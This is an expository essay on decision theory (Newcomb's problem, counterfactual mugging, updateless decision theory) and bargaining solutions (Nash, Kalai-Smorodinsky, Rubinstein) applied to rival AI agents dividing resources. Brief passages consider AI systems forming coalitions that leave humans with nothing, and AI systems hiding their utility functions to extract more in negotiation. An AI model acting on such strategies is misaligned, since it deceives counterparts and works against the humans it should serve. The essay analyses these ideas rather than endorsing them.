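# Bargaining between AI agents with different values, and whether one agent's agreement with its environment extends to rivals

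## What does it mean for an agent to reach an agreement with its environment?

When two AI systems want different things made from the same matter, they face a bargaining problem. Suppose that one system values paperclips, the other values staples, and both need the steel in a single yard. They must either agree on how to use the steel or fight over it, which may destroy some of it. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies how they might divide it. A separate body of work in decision theory concerns a single agent choosing a rule of conduct in a world that responds to the rule itself, for instance because someone can predict what the agent will do. An agent that adopts the best such rule is informally said to have made a deal with the universe. The staple system is part of the paperclip system's universe, so the deal might extend to it. That depends on whether the paperclip system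 can treat it like the rest of a responsive world, even though the staple system is choosing a rule of its own.

An agent's *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to maximise the expected value of that number. The function's zero and unit are arbitrary, so if the paperclip system and the staple system both score 10, it does not follow that they are equally well off. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent will do in every situation it might observe. A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before observing anything. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes in which no agent can be made better off without making another worse off. A division of the yard that leaves good steel to rust is not on the frontier, because either system could have used the steel. A *rival* is another agent that has a different utility function, chooses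 its own policy, and can take the first agent's policy into account.

### Two readings of the phrase

"Deal with the universe" has no standard definition, and people can mean two different things by it.

On one reading, an agent reaches an *agreement with its environment* when it fixes a policy in advance and the world's response is a set function of that policy. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can simply read the applicant's source code, and wants to hire someone who would not steal even with no chance of being caught. An applicant whose policy is to steal when nobody is looking loses the job, although no theft has happened. This is an agreement only in a loose sense, because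 the environment has no interests of its own in the matter and cannot hold out for better terms.

On the other reading, the parties to the deal are the agent's own versions in different possible worlds. Before a coin lands, for example, the version that will see heads may accept a loss because the version that will see tails gains more from it. In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started much of this literature, credits the approach with preserving an agent's coordination with its "counterfactual other selves". Because those selves share a utility function and a prior, they have little to negotiate unless the agent lets each of its hypotheses about the world bargain as a separate party.

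### Three cases

The physicist William Newcomb devised the oldest of the standard puzzles, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes a version in which a being called the Predictor offers a person two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take box B alone or both boxes. The Predictor has already put the million in box B if it expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the person to take both. It has played a thousand such games and predicted every choice correctly.

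Suppose the Predictor forecasts correctly with probability *p*, whether a person takes one box or both. On average, people who take one box receive *p* × $1,000,000, and people who take both receive (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The first amount is larger whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005, so the argument for taking one box requires a Predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory picks the act it would be most glad to learn it had picked, so it accepts this calculation and takes one box. An agent that follows causal decision theory rejects the calculation because it judges an act by its effects, and its choice now can't change what is in box B. Whatever the box contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more: $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it isn't.

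Both theories, however, recommend that an agent irrevocably resolve to take one box if it can do so before the Predictor makes its forecast, because the resolution would cause the Predictor to fill the box. Yudkowsky notes that every decision theory recommends this, and he uses the point to distinguish Newcomb's problem from cases of mere correlation. In one such case, a gene makes people prone both to fatal throat abscesses and to chewing gum, but gum itself protects against abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die; among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing is evidence of having the gene, but nobody has a reason to resolve in advance to avoid gum, because resolving would not change whether they have the gene. An agent can therefore reach an agreement with its environment only if the environment responds to the agent's policy, rather than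 merely being correlated with it.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without seeing the contents of box B. Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, removes that uncertainty. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, describes a selfish traveller dying of thirst in a desert who meets an equally selfish driver. The driver reads facial expressions extremely well and will take the traveller to town only if the traveller will pay $100 on arrival. Once in town, the traveller has no motive to pay. If a traveller who would reason this way says "yes" in the desert, the driver sees the lie and leaves the traveller to die.

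In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), AlephNeil assigns a value of 0 to staying in the desert, 10 to a free ride, and 9 to a ride followed by payment. Once the traveller reaches the cash machine, keeping the money is better, by 10 to 9. But if the driver reads faces perfectly, a policy of paying yields 9 and a policy of refusing yields 0. An imperfect driver will sometimes rescue a cheat and sometimes abandon an honest traveller, but paying is still the better policy as long as the driver is right more than 10 times in 19, or about 53% of the time.

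The hitchhiker at least gets something for the money. In counterfactual mugging, which Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, introduced, the agent that pays gets nothing at all in the world where it pays. A perfectly honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks for $1,000. If it lands tails, Omega hands over $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the money. (These are the stakes in Yudkowsky's retelling; Nesov had $100 and $10,000, with the sides of the coin reversed.)

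Under the prior, paying is worth ½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500, and refusing is worth $0. Nesov points out that an agent which knew of the game beforehand could hire a third party to penalise it for refusing. His agent can't do this, because it learns of the game only after the coin has landed. Paying is the better policy when Omega forecasts correctly more than 50.05% of the time. This is the same threshold as for the Predictor in Newcomb's problem, because the coin halves both the cost and the gain and leaves their ratio unchanged.

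### Timeless and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory so that an agent following it would take one box, pay the driver and still chew the gum. The theory keeps the causal theorist's diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, but adds a node for the abstract computation that the agent performs when it decides. The agent treats its choice as a choice of what this computation returns. A similar node for 7 × 8 could explain why two calculators in different cities show the same digits. Arrows run from the new node to the agent's act and to the Predictor's forecast, because the Predictor made its forecast by working out what the computation would return. For each possible output, the agent supposes that the computation returns it, follows the arrows and works out the expected utility. It then acts on the output with the highest expected utility. In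 Newcomb's problem, the output "one box" leads both to the agent taking one box and to that box being full. In the gum case, no arrow runs from the computation to the gene, so the agent chews the gum.

This method fails on counterfactual mugging. An agent that has seen the coin land heads and updated on it knows that it can't get the million, whatever its computation returns. Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, meaning the only one an agent would not want to reprogram itself to avoid. He added that he had no general theory that produced this answer.

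A few weeks later Wei Dai supplied one in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), where he asked what an agent's source code, S, should return when it receives an input X that contains all of the agent's memories and sensory data. S contains a list of programs, each a complete description of a way the world might be, and a utility function over how those programs run. When S receives X, it finds every place where the programs call S with that input, or compute something that logically depends on the result, as a predictor's model of S does. S then uses a component that Dai calls a "mathematical intuition" to estimate how all the programs would run for each output it could give, and returns the output with the highest expected utility.

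S keeps the worlds that its observations have ruled out throughout this procedure, which is why the theory came to be called *updateless*. Dai illustrated this by writing counterfactual mugging as a short program. S starts with $100, and the program runs once for each side of the coin. If S pays when asked, its balance is $0 in one run and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, it ends with $100 in both. Paying therefore gains S an average of $4,950, as Nesov had calculated for the same stakes.

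An agent that never updates can still learn, in the sense that its output depends on its input. In Dai's second example, S guesses the colour of balls drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white, and is scored for accuracy. After any sequence of draws, S's best output is the proportion of red balls left, which a conventional reasoner would reach by updating. Updateless and ordinary agents act differently only where the action in one branch affects the payoff in another.

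The first version, UDT 1.0, had a flaw. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on LessWrong, the online forum where most of this work appeared, illustrates it with another coin. An experimenter tosses the coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. UDT 1.0 optimises its answers to heads and tails separately. If it expects to choose $10 on tails, then $10 is its best choice on heads, and vice versa. An agent that expects to choose $10 will therefore do so, even though choosing $20 on both sides would pay more.

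UDT 1.1 chooses the whole table of answers at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule formally. Let *f* be a possible policy, a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and let *E* be a way that the world programs might run. The agent computes

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) · U(*E*), summed over all *E*,

where M(*f*, *E*) is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to *E* if the agent implements *f*, and U is the utility function. The agent finds the policy *f*\* with the highest EU before it looks at its input, and on receiving X it returns *f*\*(X). With two sides of a coin and two sums of money there are four policies. Always saying "$10" earns $10, always saying "$20" earns $20, and the two mixed policies earn nothing, so UDT 1.1 says "$20" whichever side it sees.

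Two branches of a single agent, with the same values and the same prior, could fail to coordinate as long as each took the other's answer as given. The repair was to have one optimiser choose both answers. Two rivals have no shared optimiser, so they would have to build one to use the same repair.

AlephNeil showed that the whole scheme amounts to solving a one-player game. The game is a tree with three kinds of branching point. At the first kind, the Player moves, and must make the same move at every point where the Player has the same information. At the second, Nature moves, with probabilities fixed from the start. At the third, what AlephNeil calls telepathic robots take the branch that the Player's strategy dictates, even if the Player has not yet acted on that strategy and never will. Omega and the driver in the desert are both telepathic robots.

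Once the Player's strategy is fixed, the robots' moves follow from it. Nature's probabilities are already given, so every path through the tree has a definite probability and ends in a definite utility. Each strategy therefore has a single expected utility, and the updateless agent picks the strategy with the highest. An agent that updates would first rule out every path that does not pass through its present position, including the paths on which the robots reward it. AlephNeil adds that replacing a robot's branching point with one for the Player, under the same information, leaves the decision problem unchanged. The two readings of the "deal", that the world responds to the policy and that another instance of the agent moves at that point, therefore describe the same tree.

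### The causal theorist's objection

Many philosophers think that paying Omega is a mistake, because the coin has already landed and the payment gains nothing. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes the same objection to a later theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that shares the timeless verdicts. In his example, a blackmailer threatens to ruin someone unless they make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people well, though not perfectly, and the victim is certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing cannot deter anyone. Under the theory, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz replies that the victim has already received one, so a life without the threat is no longer an option.

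Schwarz also disputes the claim that agents of this sort do better. He argues that among people facing the blackmailer, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if we count the threats they never receive, and even that depends on the environment, since we can imagine one that punishes specifically the agents who follow the new theory. Schwarz would rather change an agent's desires than its decision theory, since a causal reasoner proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission also refuses blackmail.

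The reply starts from consistency over time. In another post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz states a condition that is central to much of the debate, that a plan is rational to choose in advance if and only if it is rational to carry out at each step. Causal decision theory violates this condition in the desert case, because the traveller would plan to pay but would not pay once in town. Its defenders can answer that a "sophisticated" chooser foresees this and never makes the plan, which restores consistency, but the traveller still dies.

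In a symmetrical version of the mugging, the cost of refusing is harder to dismiss as bad luck. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent with a policy of paying ends up $9,900 richer either way, while an agent with a policy of refusing gets nothing. The payer hasn't sacrificed the actual world for an imaginary one, although a causal theorist can still say, as in Newcomb's problem, that Omega has chosen to reward irrationality.

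Much of the gap between causal and updateless agents closes if the causal agent can bind itself early enough. According to LessWrong's article, a causal agent that faces Omega will commit to paying before Omega scans it, because the commitment causes the scan to show a payer. After the scan it will refuse, even if nobody has yet looked at the coin. In a comment on his *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni adds that making commitments where they influence other people's predictions does not make a causal agent updateless everywhere else. That seems right, and it narrows the dispute. For someone who writes an AI system's code before any predictor reads it, the causal and updateless recommendations are largely the same. They differ over games that the agent learns of too late, and there Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its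 case from neutral premises.

His technical complaint is more damaging. The theories depend on what would happen if a fixed computation returned something that it does not return. That is a mathematical impossibility, and anything follows from an impossibility. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that fails in this way. It must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and it searches for a proof that one choice leads to more money than the other. If it ever proved "taking the $5 yields $5, and taking the $10 yields $0", it would take the $5. The second half of the statement would then be true only because the program does not take the $10. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, this circularity makes the statement provable, so a program that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5. Dai himself listed reasoning about such logical consequences as an open problem.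 Updateless decision theory specifies which policy is best given estimates of what each policy leads to, but not how to obtain those estimates.

### When the agreement holds

The theory was built for one agent, and AlephNeil says explicitly that it covers other players only by treating them as robots whose behaviour can be read from their source code. If a second player had its own utility function, fixing the first player's strategy would no longer fix the probability of each path through the tree, and "the best strategy" would have no definite meaning until the second player's behaviour was specified.

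The agent also needs a single prior, and the terms of the agreement depend on it. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, that pays $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. With Nesov's stakes, paying Omega remains the best policy only if the agent thinks the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is less than about one in three. The theory doesn't determine what that probability should be. Demski and Garrabrant add that the prior has to contain every situation the agent might face. An agent smaller than its world will run into possibilities that its earlier self never considered, and it will have no policy for them.

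The remaining condition is that the environment's response depends only on the agent's own choice in the case at hand. In 2009 Yudkowsky wrote that his theory works only where other agents' decisions "can be viewed as functions of one argument", namely that choice. Newcomb's problem meets the condition by stipulation, since the puzzle specifies how the Predictor reacts to each choice. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If the two players reason identically, the game meets the condition by symmetry, because an agent that knows its twin will mirror its choice can treat the twin's move as a function of its own.

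An agent can reach an agreement with its environment even when the environment contains another intelligent agent. Demski and Garrabrant give a card game in which Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars whatever the card is, and Bob's payoff rewards him for stating exactly what he believes. Never showing a card keeps Bob at one half and costs Alice 25 cents. When she holds a low card, she could lose nothing by showing it, because Bob would say 0. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will take a hidden card to be high, and she will lose a full dollar whenever she draws high, which costs her 50 cents on average. The agreement holds even though Bob reasons and has his own interests, because his incentives leave him one sensible response to each of Alice's policies.

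A different formal model shows the limit of this kind of agreement. *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), by the pseudonymous cousin_it, models the agent and the world as two programs, with the agent's program inside the world's. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I return this action, the world returns that utility", then returns the action with the highest proven utility. It takes only one of the actions it considers, but the reasoning is sound because the agent makes the premise about that action true by taking it. cousin_it warned that the method fails if agent A tries to reason about agent B in the same way. This follows from the construction, since A cannot make a premise about B's output true.

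The staple system is in B's position. If the paperclip system fixes a policy of taking nine-tenths of the steel, it does well if the staple system accepts the rest, and badly if the staple system has a policy of fighting whenever its share is below half. The paperclip system cannot treat either response as a fixed fact in its tree, because the staple system may have chosen its response in light of the paperclip system's policy. Each system's choice then depends on how the other's choice depends on it. The second reading of the deal does not solve this problem. The version of an agent that pays Omega gives up $1,000 for another version with the same utility function, and the trade is good by that function. But steel that goes into staples is worth nothing to the paperclip system in any possible world, so the paperclip system will give up steel only for something in return.

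## How does bargaining theory choose between outcomes that rivals rank differently?

The paperclip system will give up steel only for something in return, and bargaining theory is a way to work out how much. Many divisions of the yard are better for both systems than a fight, but the two systems rank those divisions in opposite orders. In the theory, each possible agreement is a point whose coordinates are the agents' utilities, and these points make up the *feasible set*. The *disagreement point* is what each agent gets if they reach no agreement. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one outcome from the feasible set, given the disagreement point.

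Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that an agreement needs everyone's consent, whereas any agent can bring about disagreement alone. The theory also lets agents agree on lotteries, such as a coin toss for the whole yard. It values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, so agents need utility functions and not just rankings. Kıbrıs also reports Lloyd Shapley's 1969 result that, for two agents, the only rules that depend solely on how they rank outcomes are dictatorship by one agent and permanent disagreement.

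Suppose that A and B must share one unit of matter, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. If A takes a share *x*, A values it at *x* and B values the rest at √(1 − *x*). B has diminishing returns, since a quarter of the stock already gives it half the utility of the whole. Every division that uses up the stock is on the Pareto frontier, so efficiency alone doesn't settle anything. (Kıbrıs works through the same numbers as a negotiation over tariffs.)

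### Nash's product of gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set out conditions that an agreement between two rational agents should meet. The later literature usually states them as four axioms:

- Pareto optimality: the agents settle on an outcome that lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of an agent's utility function does not change the physical outcome. If B multiplies all its utilities by 100, it gets no more and no less matter.
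- Symmetry: if the feasible set and disagreement point look the same with the agents swapped, the agents get equal utility. Their values may still be entirely unlike. Nash describes this as equality of bargaining skill.
- Contraction independence, which Nash's successors often call independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the agents would settle on some outcome, and other outcomes then turn out to be unavailable, they still settle on it.

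Nash defends the last axiom by arguing that two agents who regard an outcome as a fair bargain should be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the alternatives.

The only rule that satisfies all four picks the outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point. Here the product is *x*√(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* = 2(1 − *x*), so A gets two-thirds of the matter. A's utility is 0.667 and B's is 0.577.

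The example shows how the proof works. Scale invariance lets us multiply A's utilities by 3/2 and B's by √3, which moves the point with the largest product to (1, 1). On the new scale, no feasible point has utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, the straight line from (1, 1) to that point would contain feasible points with a product above 1. We can therefore enclose the feasible set in a larger, symmetrical one whose upper edge is the line where the utilities add up to 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require the agents to choose (1, 1) from the larger set. Contraction independence then requires them to choose it from the original set, where it is still available.

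Nash also applied the rule to barter, where the parties value goods differently. In his example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, each by his own valuation. The product of these gains, 60, is larger than for any other swap.

*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) showed that replacing Pareto optimality with an axiom of individual rationality, which concerns what each agent could get without a deal, still yields Nash's solution. Dropping only symmetry gives a family of rules that raise each agent's gain to a power representing its bargaining strength. If A had twice B's strength, A's share would rise from 0.667 to 0.8.

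Even when the two are equally strong, A gets twice as much matter as B. If B's returns were linear like A's, they would split the stock equally. B gets less because its diminishing returns make it averse to risk. It would take a guaranteed quarter of the stock over anything less than an even chance of the whole, so it fears a breakdown more than A does. Kıbrıs notes that under Nash's rule an agent generally gains when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

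This gives B a reason to lie. If B claims to value matter linearly, it gets half the stock, and its true utility rises from 0.577 to 0.707. When agents divide a single good this way, each does best to declare the least risk-averse version of its preferences, whatever the other declares. They therefore end up with equal shares. Nash avoided the problem by assuming that each party fully knows the other's preferences. That might be realistic for AI systems that can inspect each other's code, but otherwise the two-thirds split depends on B's honesty.

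### Two rules that each give up an axiom

Contraction independence is the most disputed of the axioms, and Nash's rule can leave an agent worse off when new options become available. Suppose the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1). Nash's rule gives each agent 0.75. The agents then discover a manufacturing process that adds options and removes none, so the corners become (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.7) and (0, 1). Nash's rule now gives A 1 and B only 0.7, even though the discovery could have benefited both agents.

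Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. They keep Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, but replace contraction independence with *individual monotonicity*. This axiom says that an agent must not lose when the feasible set grows, as long as the other agent's highest possible gain stays the same. Their rule gives each agent the same fraction of its highest possible gain. After the discovery above, each agent would get 0.769.

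The proof resembles Nash's, but it starts with a smaller set and enlarges it. We rescale the utilities so that each agent's best possible payoff is 1, which puts the proposed solution at a point with equal coordinates, (*k*, *k*). We then draw a symmetrical set inside the real one, with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (*k*, *k*). Symmetry and Pareto optimality select (*k*, *k*) from this set. Enlarging it to the real set leaves both best payoffs at 1, so neither agent may get less than *k*. Since (*k*, *k*) is already on the real set's frontier, the solution stays there.

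In the matter-sharing example, each agent's best payoff is 1, so the rule sets *x* = √(1 − *x*). A gets 0.618 of the matter, and both agents have a utility of 0.618.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule also has an odd consequence, which is that an agent's share can shrink when it loses the ability to use stock it would not have received anyway. Suppose A's factory can use at most 0.8 of the stock. Nash's rule still gives A 0.667, which fits in the factory. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, A's best payoff is now 0.8, so its share drops from 0.618 to 0.542.

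The egalitarian solution, which goes back to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), gives both agents the largest equal gain in utility. Under this solution, no agent ever loses when the feasible set grows, which is a stronger condition than individual monotonicity. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule fails this condition, because under it B's utility falls from 0.677 to 0.618 if A enlarges its factory so that it can use the whole stock.

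The egalitarian rule pays for this by giving up scale invariance. It agrees with Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule in the original example, at 0.618, but only because both utility functions happen to run from 0 to 1. If A doubles its utilities, the rule requires 2*x* = √(1 − *x*), and A's share falls to 0.390, even though A wants exactly what it wanted before. The rule needs some way to say that a unit of A's utility matters as much as a unit of B's. (It also guarantees only a weaker form of Pareto optimality, because insisting on equal gains can mean passing up an improvement for one agent alone.)

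*A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) shows that when each agent's payoff in a two-agent problem is scaled to run from 0 to 1, Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's select points at most √5/6, or about 0.37, apart. In the most extreme case, Nash's rule gives one agent 0.5 and the other 1, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each of them two-thirds. In the matter-sharing example, the distance is only 0.06.

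### Alternating offers

The axioms describe an agreement but not how anyone reaches it. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) proposes to derive the same solution in two ways, from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. The model economists now use most is one Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. One agent proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal they swap roles, and this continues until someone accepts. Each round of delay multiplies the value of an agent's payoff by *d*, the agent's *discount factor*, which is less than 1.

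Suppose first that both agents value matter linearly, with discount factors *d*₁ and *d*₂. Let *v*₁ be the share that agent 1 keeps when it proposes, and *v*₂ the share that agent 2 keeps when it proposes. A proposer has no reason to offer more than the other agent could get by waiting a round, so

1 − *v*₁ = *d*₂*v*₂ and 1 − *v*₂ = *d*₁*v*₁.

Solving these equations gives *v*₁ = (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

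If both discount factors are 0.9, agent 1, which proposes first, gets a share of 0.526 and agent 2 gets 0.474. Patience matters more than going first, since agent 1's share rises to 0.714 if agent 2's discount factor falls to 0.8. Rubinstein proved that the game has only one equilibrium in which neither agent relies on a threat it would not carry out. In that equilibrium the agents settle in the first round, so they lose nothing to delay.

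Agent B now has its square-root utility again, and both agents discount their utility by the same factor *d*. When B proposes, it offers A *d* times the share that A would claim as proposer. When A proposes, it offers B *d* times the utility that B would claim as proposer. If A goes first, its share is (1 − *d*²)/(1 − *d*³). This is 0.701 when *d* = 0.9 and 0.670 when *d* = 0.99, and it approaches Nash's solution of two-thirds as *d* approaches 1.

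A's proposal gives B *d* times the utility that B's own proposal would, and B's proposal gives A *d* times the utility that A's own proposal would. The product of the two agents' utilities is therefore the same for both proposals, which lie on either side of the point where that product is largest. As the time between offers shrinks, *d* approaches 1 and the proposals converge on that point.

The result supports Nash's axioms, but it depends on both agents being equally impatient. If one agent discounts twice as fast per hour as the other, rapid offers lead to a weighted version of Nash's rule, and two agents with linear values would split what is at stake one-third to two-thirds. A risk that the talks collapse between rounds can replace impatience. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), a study of bargains between agents too far apart to communicate, states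 that the equilibrium then approaches Nash's solution as the risk approaches zero.

The choice also depends on the agents knowing each other's utilities. Wolitzky (2024) observes in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* that most real bargaining involves some delay, and that private information is a leading explanation. An agent that doesn't know what the other would accept may offer too little, and the other may refuse an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one.

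Private information also changes who benefits from rapid offers. Wolitzky describes a seller who makes every offer and knows only that the buyer's value for the good is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the seller could commit to one price, it would charge 0.5. Without that commitment, the buyer expects the price to fall and waits, so the seller has to open at only 0.24 when *d* = 0.9 and 0.09 when *d* = 0.99. When offers come in quick succession, the informed agent gets nearly all the gains. An AI system that can hide its utility function may therefore get far more than Nash's solution would give it.

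### A third agent

Nash's axioms extend to any number of agents, though Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that no model of negotiation among more than two has become standard. The extension is straightforward if every agent has a veto. Suppose a third agent, C, also values matter linearly. Maximising the product of all three gains gives A and C each 0.4 of the stock and B 0.2.

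Problems arise when some of the agents can reach a binding agreement without the others. The economist Robin Hanson put the problem to Yudkowsky, who described it in his 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory*. Ten selfish agents must divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four excluded agents an eighth each, keeping a quarter each for themselves. All six members of the new majority gain. But two of the agents with an eighth can then join the four newly excluded agents, and all six can take a sixth each.

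This never ends, because six agents can overturn any division of the pie. The four agents with the largest shares must have something, so the other six can vote to take it and divide it among themselves, which makes each of the six better off. Even an equal split fails, since any six agents could raise their shares from a tenth to a sixth. In game theory, the *core* is the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for all of its members, so the core of this game is empty.

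With only three agents, the offers can continue indefinitely. If A and B split the pie equally, C can offer B 55% and keep 45%. A can then offer C 50%. One commenter on the post argued that bargaining costs, or a deadline at an unpredictable moment, would push the agents towards equal shares. That is plausible, but the cost or deadline would then determine the outcome, rather than the voting rule.

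Hanson concluded that in a society of humans and AI systems under one constitution, the AI systems could not conspire to exclude the humans. He reasoned that other coalitions would outbid any conspiracy, so the old constitution would survive. Yudkowsky was right not to rely on this. If every arrangement can be outbid, so can the constitution, and the argument gives no reason for the cycle of bids to stop at the constitution rather than at an arrangement that leaves the humans with nothing.

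In Hanson's game, a majority can take what the minority has. Treutlein instead considers agents who each control their own resources, and whose utilities are sums of what each agent contributes. The core is then never empty, provided that a coalition expects the agents outside it to choose, from the policies that are efficient for them, the one that is worst for the coalition. Nash's solution may still lie outside the core, in which case some of the agents would do better to leave. Whether a third AI system destabilises a bargain thus depends on whether two of the systems can seize the other's resources or can only withhold their own.

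### The argument from randomisation

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule are both irrational. Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible object to one of two agents. If lotteries are allowed, both rules recommend tossing a coin rather than simply giving the object to either agent, so an arbitrator who followed them would strictly prefer the toss to either of its results. But under expected utility theory, the value of a coin toss is the average of the values of its results, so it can't exceed both.

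Peitler turns this into an axiom, *no benefit of randomisation*. An outcome that is among the best without lotteries must still be among the best when lotteries are allowed. *Relative utilitarianism* is the only rule that satisfies this axiom, weaker versions of the usual axioms, and a requirement that any mixture of two equally good outcomes be just as good as either. It scales each agent's utility to run from 0 at disagreement to 1 at its best outcome, then maximises the sum. In the matter-sharing example, it maximises *x* + √(1 − *x*) and gives A three-quarters of the stock.

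Peitler rejects the objection that the coin toss is fairer. He suggests that people may value a public toss because they care about procedure, because it breaks a tie, or because it prevents favouritism. He argues that there would be no reason to prefer the toss if an unbiased arbitrator made it in secret.

There are two objections to rejecting the older rules for AI systems on this basis. First, as Peitler says, the new axiom has no effect when lotteries are always available, which is the setting that Nash and Kalai and Smorodinsky assumed. Only extensions of their rules to other settings violate it. The second, more serious objection is that an arbitrator has preferences of its own, but A and B have no joint preference that could be inconsistent. An agent that is certain to lose the object gains nothing from the agreement and has no reason to sign it, whereas it would have reason to sign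 for half a chance of the object. The axiom is compelling only if the rivals have already agreed to act as one agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities.

Relative utilitarianism also does poorly as a way to settle disputes. When both agents value matter linearly, every efficient division has the same sum, including those that give everything to one side, so the rule can't choose between them. A slight change to the problem then makes it select an extreme division. In Steinerberger's example, the agents can split a payoff of 1 in any way, but one agent can also get the full 1 while the other gets a tiny amount. The utilitarian rule selects that lopsided outcome, while Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule give each agent about half.

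### Which axioms would AI agents accept?

An agent has little reason to accept an axiom that leaves it with less matter. In the example, A ranks relative utilitarianism first, Nash's rule second, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule third, while B ranks them in the opposite order. The agents' disagreement over outcomes can therefore become a disagreement over axioms.

The case for scale invariance is the strongest. Paperclips and staples have no common unit of value, so if a rule depends on the units, each agent has a reason to choose units that favor it. The exception is when both agents value some common resource linearly, as two firms may value money, and Treutlein argues that splitting the gains equally makes sense only then. The case for Pareto optimality is nearly as strong when the agents know each other's utilities, since violating it wastes matter.

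Symmetry is harder to defend. A system that can wait longer than its rival, or that could win a fight, has no reason to bargain as if they were equals. The disagreement point can reflect some of its advantage, and threats can move that point. Nash excluded threats in his first paper by assuming that neither party can affect the other without its consent, but two AI systems in one steel yard can affect each other without consent.

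A game by Eric van Damme (1986), described by Kıbrıs, gives a better argument for contraction independence than Nash's own. Each agent names a bargaining rule. If the rules conflict, the agents discard every outcome that gives either of them more than its own rule awarded it, then apply both rules again to what is left. Suppose A names Nash's rule and B names Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Nash's outcome survives each round, so A's rule keeps choosing it. But B's best remaining payoff shrinks each time, and its rule awards A 0.618, then 0.644, then 0.656, and eventually 0.667. Van Damme showed that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both agents to name Nash's. However, B would have to agree to this procedure first, and it has good reason to refuse.

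Nash's rule can also be derived by replacing contraction independence with a different axiom. This axiom requires that if some agents take their agreed payoffs and leave, the rest have no reason to renegotiate their part of the bargain. Treutlein finds it very appealing, and it bears directly on groups of AI systems. If A, B and C share the stock by Nash's rule and C leaves with its 0.4, A and B would divide the remaining 0.6 as before. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, A and C get 0.414 each, but applying the rule again after C leaves would cut A's share to 0.362.

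Treutlein concludes that Nash's solution could serve as a *Schelling point*, an outcome that agents choose independently because it stands out. An agent that looks for plausible axioms may expect similar agents to do the same and find the same ones. Treutlein admits that this is a judgement of psychological plausibility and not a theorem. If agents choose different solutions, even a small mismatch between their claims can prevent a deal. For example, if A insists on the 0.667 of the stock that it gets under Nash's solution, and B insists on the 0.382 that it gets under Kalai and Smorodinsky's, their claims exceed the stock by only 5%, but both get nothing if neither yields.

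## What happens in a shared world if the talks fail?

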